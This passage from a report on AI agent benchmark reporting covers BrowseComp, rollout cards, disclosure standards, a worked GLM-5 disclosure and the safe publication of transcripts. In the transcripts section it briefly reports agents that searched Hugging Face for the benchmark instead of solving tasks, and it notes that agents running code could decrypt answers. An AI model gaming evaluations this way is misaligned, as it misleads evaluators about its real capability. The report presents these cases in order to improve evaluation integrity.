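The dates matter for the model too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that providers silently redirect the names of hosted models, so two runs of "GPT-4o" six months apart may have tested different models. They also ask for a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents of the software environment, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different environment. None of the eight agent benchmark papers they audited fully met this requirement.

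Token totals need to come with the rule used to count them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a single request that one tool logged as 260,421 input tokens and another as 130,213, because the two treat cached text differently. A search agent resends its history every round, and much of that text may be cached, so the choice of rule could nearly double a BrowseComp total. Retries cause a similar problem. The coding scaffold SWE-agent counts the cost of every attempt, while the smaller mini-swe-agent counts only the last.

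Sorting failures by type can change how readers interpret a low score. Ghosh's *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), a guide that Hugging Face published in November, builds a test in which agents analyse laboratory spectra. According to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, gpt-oss-120B failed 13 attempts. It produced no results file in 11 of them and a wrong analysis in the other two. The score counts all 13 the same way, and the difference was visible only in the logs.

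When evaluators report their tests of what caused a gap, they should include the changes that made no difference to the score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, recommends disclosing the tuning budget of every baseline. If one evaluator tries a single configuration and another tries twenty, they may publish the same score, but the second evaluator's score is better evidence that the model is hard to improve with those tools.

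### Rollout cards

A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the rollouts along with the score, in a package they call a rollout card. It contains:

- The rollout record, with the task, the environment, every message, tool call and result, any files the agent produced, the timings, and how the attempt ended.
- The reporting rules, meaning the code and settings that turned those records into each published score. They cover grading, failed runs and averaging.
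- A "drops manifest" for each score, which lists the data the calculation used, what it filtered out and what information the score therefore loses.
- Release details, which specify whether the public version is complete, redacted, restricted or only a summary, and give the reason for anything missing.

Suppose the page reader times out in round 40 of the lighthouse search, ending the run. The record keeps the first 39 rounds and lists the timeout as the reason the run ended. Under the reporting rule, a timeout counts as a wrong answer. According to the drops manifest, the accuracy calculation used only the final answer and the reference, and ignored the searches. Another evaluator can then count the timeouts, recalculate the score without them, or check whether the agent had already found Skarrow.

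Masters and colleagues have good evidence that such details usually go unreported. They inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They also compare how four implementations of SWE-bench would handle a task that timed out. The official code counts the task as a failure. Another implementation may retry it and record a success. The other two drop it from the total.

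Inspect AI, the framework behind Inspect Evals, did better than most in this audit. It reports errors on individual questions by default, but a commonly used option lets a run continue past errors without counting them by type. An evaluator who uses that option for BrowseComp has to make that count separately.

The paper lists 37 reporting discrepancies, but they provide limited evidence about accuracy. Twenty-two concern task success, nine concern cost or tokens, and six concern timing. By the researchers' own classification, only five of the 37 rescore the same output, and four of those concern tokens or cost. The fifth is a 15.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between SWE-agent and Agentless, which both used GPT-4o but are different agents and submitted different patches. When Masters and colleagues excluded tasks with no submitted patch, the gap shrank to 13.3 points. The reporting rule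 therefore accounts for 2.3 points, and the rest could be a real difference between the agents.

Their regrading experiment is more convincing, and it includes BrowseComp. Four graders scored 5,064 saved answers, four times the size of the benchmark. The graders' scores spanned 4.17 points, and they disagreed on 274 answers. The comparison includes rule-based grading as well as language-model judges, so two capable judges with the official prompt would probably differ by less. Measuring these differences required the saved answers.

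Saved answers alone can't explain most search gaps, though. The BrowseComp card that Masters and colleagues released contains prompts, responses and outcomes but not full search histories, so it can be used to regrade answers but not to find a leaked page or an unreadable PDF. Rollout cards also can't stop someone from choosing which results to publish, as the paper acknowledges.

### Other reporting standards

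Several groups have proposed standards that overlap with the checklist. Moghadasi and Ghaderi use five fields (benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, cost and failures) and score each as absent, partial or disclosed. Their rules are usefully strict. For example, "greedy decoding" alone doesn't count as full disclosure of the model settings, and a paragraph about typical mistakes doesn't count as a breakdown of failures. The eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older question-and-answer benchmarks. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. One person scored everything in a single pass, so the averages are approximate.

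*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a "minimal reproducible evaluation package" with similar contents, including exact code versions, full logs, failure categories and confidence intervals. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) also require each run to have a complete log, a final outcome and a record of the software that produced it before it can support a published claim. They keep rejected runs and the reasons for rejecting them. Their release admits 930 rows of data and excludes 1,184, so a reader who saw only the number admitted would know little about how they chose the evidence.

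*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format and a public database for results from many sources. Each record lists who ran the test, through which host, with which settings and with what uncertainty. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. The database also keeps conflicting scores as valid records. For example, it includes scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because two evaluation programs handled the test differently. Contributors fix errors through explicit corrections or retractions rather than silently changing the original record.

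This format works well for disclosing a BrowseComp gap because it can hold tool settings and complete tool-call logs. But most of its fields are optional, so a valid record can still omit the search service or the turn cap. An evaluator should fill in the checklist first, then export it to a shared format.

### Current practice

Most published scores come with very little of this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developer's records included 0% of these settings and the outsider's included 16.6%. Some developers may have published settings in an appendix that the databases didn't capture, so their true rate could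 be higher.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. People may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the original score, so this doesn't mean half of all unchecked scores would fail to reproduce.

Inspect Evals has one of the clearer public comparisons for BrowseComp. Its table puts "Theirs" and "Ours" on adjacent rows, gives the signed difference, and marks the runs that used only part of the benchmark. But it has no intervals or failure counts and doesn't name the judge, so readers can't tell whether the models graded themselves.

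Epoch AI discloses more about its runs. For most of its benchmarks, readers can open a log with every model response, how it was graded and the number of tokens. Its note on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA gap is carefully worded, giving the uncertainty and leaving open which setting was responsible. The error bars on Epoch AI's charts extend one standard error on each side of the score, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

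Leaderboards often put different configurations in a single ranking. Masters and colleagues list six pairs of SWE-bench leaderboard results in which both entries use the same model but their scores differ by 3.4 to 19.6 points. Such a ranking is suitable for finding the best complete system, but comparing models requires holding the scaffold constant. The BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard makes this easier by letting readers filter agents by retriever, and it ranks the retrievers separately.

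### A model disclosure for GLM-5

The plain-loop run of GLM-5 by Xia and colleagues is a good worked example, although they weren't trying to check Zhipu's score. A disclosure could read as follows, with italics marking details to fill in from the run's records.

> GLM-5 scored 44.6% on 100 BrowseComp questions in a plain ReAct loop, averaged over five runs, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 54%. Zhipu reports 55.3% without context management in the text of its technical report, which is 10.7 points higher. If that figure comes from one run of all 1,266 questions, its interval is about 53% to 58%, and the interval for the gap is about 1 to 20 points. Zhipu's other scores, 62.0% and 75.9%, use context management and are not the right comparison for this run. The evaluation ran from *first date* to *last date*, and *file name* lists the questions and how they were chosen. The scaffold came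 from Tongyi DeepResearch, *code version*. The agent searched with Serper, which returned ten results per query, and Qwen3-30B-A3B extracted the relevant parts of each page. GLM-5 ran on *host or engine, precision and sampling settings*. The agent kept its full history in a window of about 200,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns, and no run ended at either limit. *Judge model, prompt and number of passes* graded the answers. After *number* retries, *number* model calls and *number* page fetches still failed, and the evaluators counted the affected runs as *treatment*. The blocklist is in *file name*, and a search of the transcripts found *number* leaked answers. The run used *number* tool calls and *number* tokens and cost *amount*. Zhipu's agent could open pages, search within them and run Python, while this agent received extracts and had no Python tool. Zhipu does not state its search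 service, turn cap or number of runs. No test has isolated the effect of these differences, so the full 10.7 points remain unexplained, though an unusually hard sample of questions could account for part of the gap. GLM-5's lower score under this configuration does not establish that Zhipu's score is wrong.

The intervals assume that GLM-5's runs vary about as much as GLM-4.7's. Someone with the results for each question could calculate the intervals directly. The wide interval for the gap is probably the most useful part of the statement.

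### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The model scored lower under this configuration" | a properly working run and a gap larger than chance would explain |
| "The search tool accounts for five points" | runs that differ only in the search tool |
| "The reported score did not reproduce" | the developer's full configuration, comparable questions and a gap larger than chance |
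| "The reported score is too high" | the developer's own outputs, showing an error in grading, counting or leak handling |
| "The developer inflated its score" | proof of the error, and evidence that the developer knew or meant to mislead |

An outside run alone can't support the last claim, because it only shows what happened in the outsider's configuration. The claim needs evidence from the developer's side, such as records showing that staff knowingly counted leaked answers the agent had copied, dropped failed questions without saying so, or presented the best of twenty runs as typical. Evidence that the developer had tested a stronger model than the one it named would also count.

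A developer that chooses a favourable configuration and describes it accurately has reported a real score that others can try to match. If it leaves out the turn cap or search service, critics can fairly call the disclosure incomplete. Neither a favourable configuration nor a mistake proves that the developer meant to mislead. Anthropic, for example, corrected its own scores after finding leaked answers.

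Claims about budgets need similar care. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of studies of agents' tools and skills, argues that an exact claim of equal budgets requires a common limit set in advance and the same rules for spending it. The claim isn't justified if two agents just happened to use about the same number of tokens. PyTorchKR describes a Terminal-Bench audit in which changing the scaffold lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap narrowed when the agents had more time per task, so reporting only that the model did worse in that scaffold would have left out the most important condition, the time limit.

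Researchers can also overclaim when scores agree. Inspect Evals' 10% for o1 has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%, so it is consistent with OpenAI's score but too imprecise to confirm it.

### Publishing transcripts without leaking answers

Full transcripts are the best evidence for explaining a gap, but they contain the questions and often the answers, so posting them openly could spoil the benchmark for later evaluators. If everything stays private, though, other researchers can't check the transcripts for problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that log inspection found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. That project shared all its logs, about 2.5 billion tokens.

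An evaluator can release the evidence in two parts. The public part would list each question by its row number in OpenAI's file, with the verdict, the number of tool calls, any errors and how the run ended. This reveals none of the questions or answers but lets others calculate paired comparisons and check whether failures cluster in long searches. The full transcripts would go to researchers who request access and agree not to repost them.

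Encryption gives benchmark answers only limited protection. It keeps readable answers out of ordinary web crawls, but each entry in OpenAI's BrowseComp file includes the string needed to decrypt it, so an agent that can run code could recover the answers. Evaluators should encrypt their transcripts and keep the key off the web. Epoch AI puts a CAPTCHA in front of its logs to keep bots out, and for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, it shows logs only for ten public questions.

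BrowseComp transcripts also contain copied web pages, which may raise copyright problems. The evaluator can replace each page with its address, the time of the visit and a fingerprint of the text. Others could then check whether a page had changed, but couldn't read one that had disappeared. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle, since a full BrowseComp pass would take about five gigabytes at roughly four megabytes per run, the average in one of the larger collections that Masters and colleagues released.

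Ghosh's guide recommends a similar division for benchmarks in general. According to PyTorchKR, Ghosh accepts that builders may need to protect the questions but recommends that they publish the scaffold, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. The guide also mentions a Google DeepMind pilot that uses a secure computing environment to hide the test prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. This would be hard to apply to BrowseComp because the agent has to send queries to an outside search service, and those queries can reveal much of the question.

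### Expensive runs and private tools

A full run with long searches may be too expensive for a small group, and running a subset is reasonable if the evaluator declares it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call undeclared use of a subset "silent subsetting". They regard the saving as rational but object to the silence. The evaluator should draw the questions at random before the run, publish their row numbers and keep the sample even if the first results look odd. Using the first 100 questions is easy to repeat, but they could differ from the rest if the file is ordered in any way.

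Developers may have a good reason not to release a private search tool. They can still describe what the agent receives from it, including the number of results, the length of the snippets, whether a model summarises the pages and which sites the tool blocks. They can also publish a second score using tools that anyone can buy or download. If a developer reports 76% with its private tools and 68% with public ones, an outsider who gets 67% has reproduced the second score fairly closely. The eight-point difference also gives buyers an idea of how much of the headline score depends on tools they won't have. (These scores are invented.)

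A score on BrowseComp-Plus would be a useful extra check, though not a substitute for the second live-web score.

### Contacting the developer before publication

An evaluator who finds a large gap should normally contact the developer before publishing it. The developer may spot in minutes a wrong setting that an outsider could spend weeks looking for. The message should include the completed checklist, a few failed transcripts and specific questions. A question such as "Did the 55.3% run have a turn cap?" is much harder to answer vaguely than a general request for comment.

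Two weeks is usually a reasonable deadline for the developer to reply. The developer shouldn't have a veto over publication, and the evaluator should publish the reply or note that none arrived. Asking in public can also work, as when a Hugging Face user asked Zhipu exactly what GLM-5's context rule deletes.

Contacting the developer can also bias the result, because developers have more reason to suggest changes that raise the score than to mention settings that make it too high. The evaluator should therefore save the original score before contacting them, test their suggestions one at a time, and publish both the original and revised results. If a suggestion relies on a tool or prompt that the public can't use, the evaluator should disclose that.

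### What developers owe evaluators

Developers could prevent much of this work by publishing the configuration with the score. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation* (Chlebus, 2026) counts 82 benchmarks in the release of one Qwen3.5 model and notes that developers rarely share prompts, scaffolds, scoring rules or model settings. The developer needed most of those settings to run the tests, so it could export them to a file instead of writing up all 82 tests by hand. Exporting them should take much less effort than reconstructing them from outside.

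For every BrowseComp score they report, developers should disclose at least the context rule, caps, tools, judge, number of runs and treatment of leaks. A developer that uses context management should also put its plain-loop score in the results table. StepFun disclosed its prompts, number of runs and step limit, which shows that a company can publish much of this without giving away its model.

The most useful addition would be a list of which questions the model got right in each run. For each run, it would need only 1,266 row numbers, each marked right or wrong, and it wouldn't reveal the answers. With such a list from Zhipu, anyone could calculate GLM-5's score on the same 100 questions that Xia and colleagues used. A score of 46% would mean that the sample explained most of the 10.7-point gap, while 55% would let the evaluator rule out a hard sample and concentrate on the configuration.
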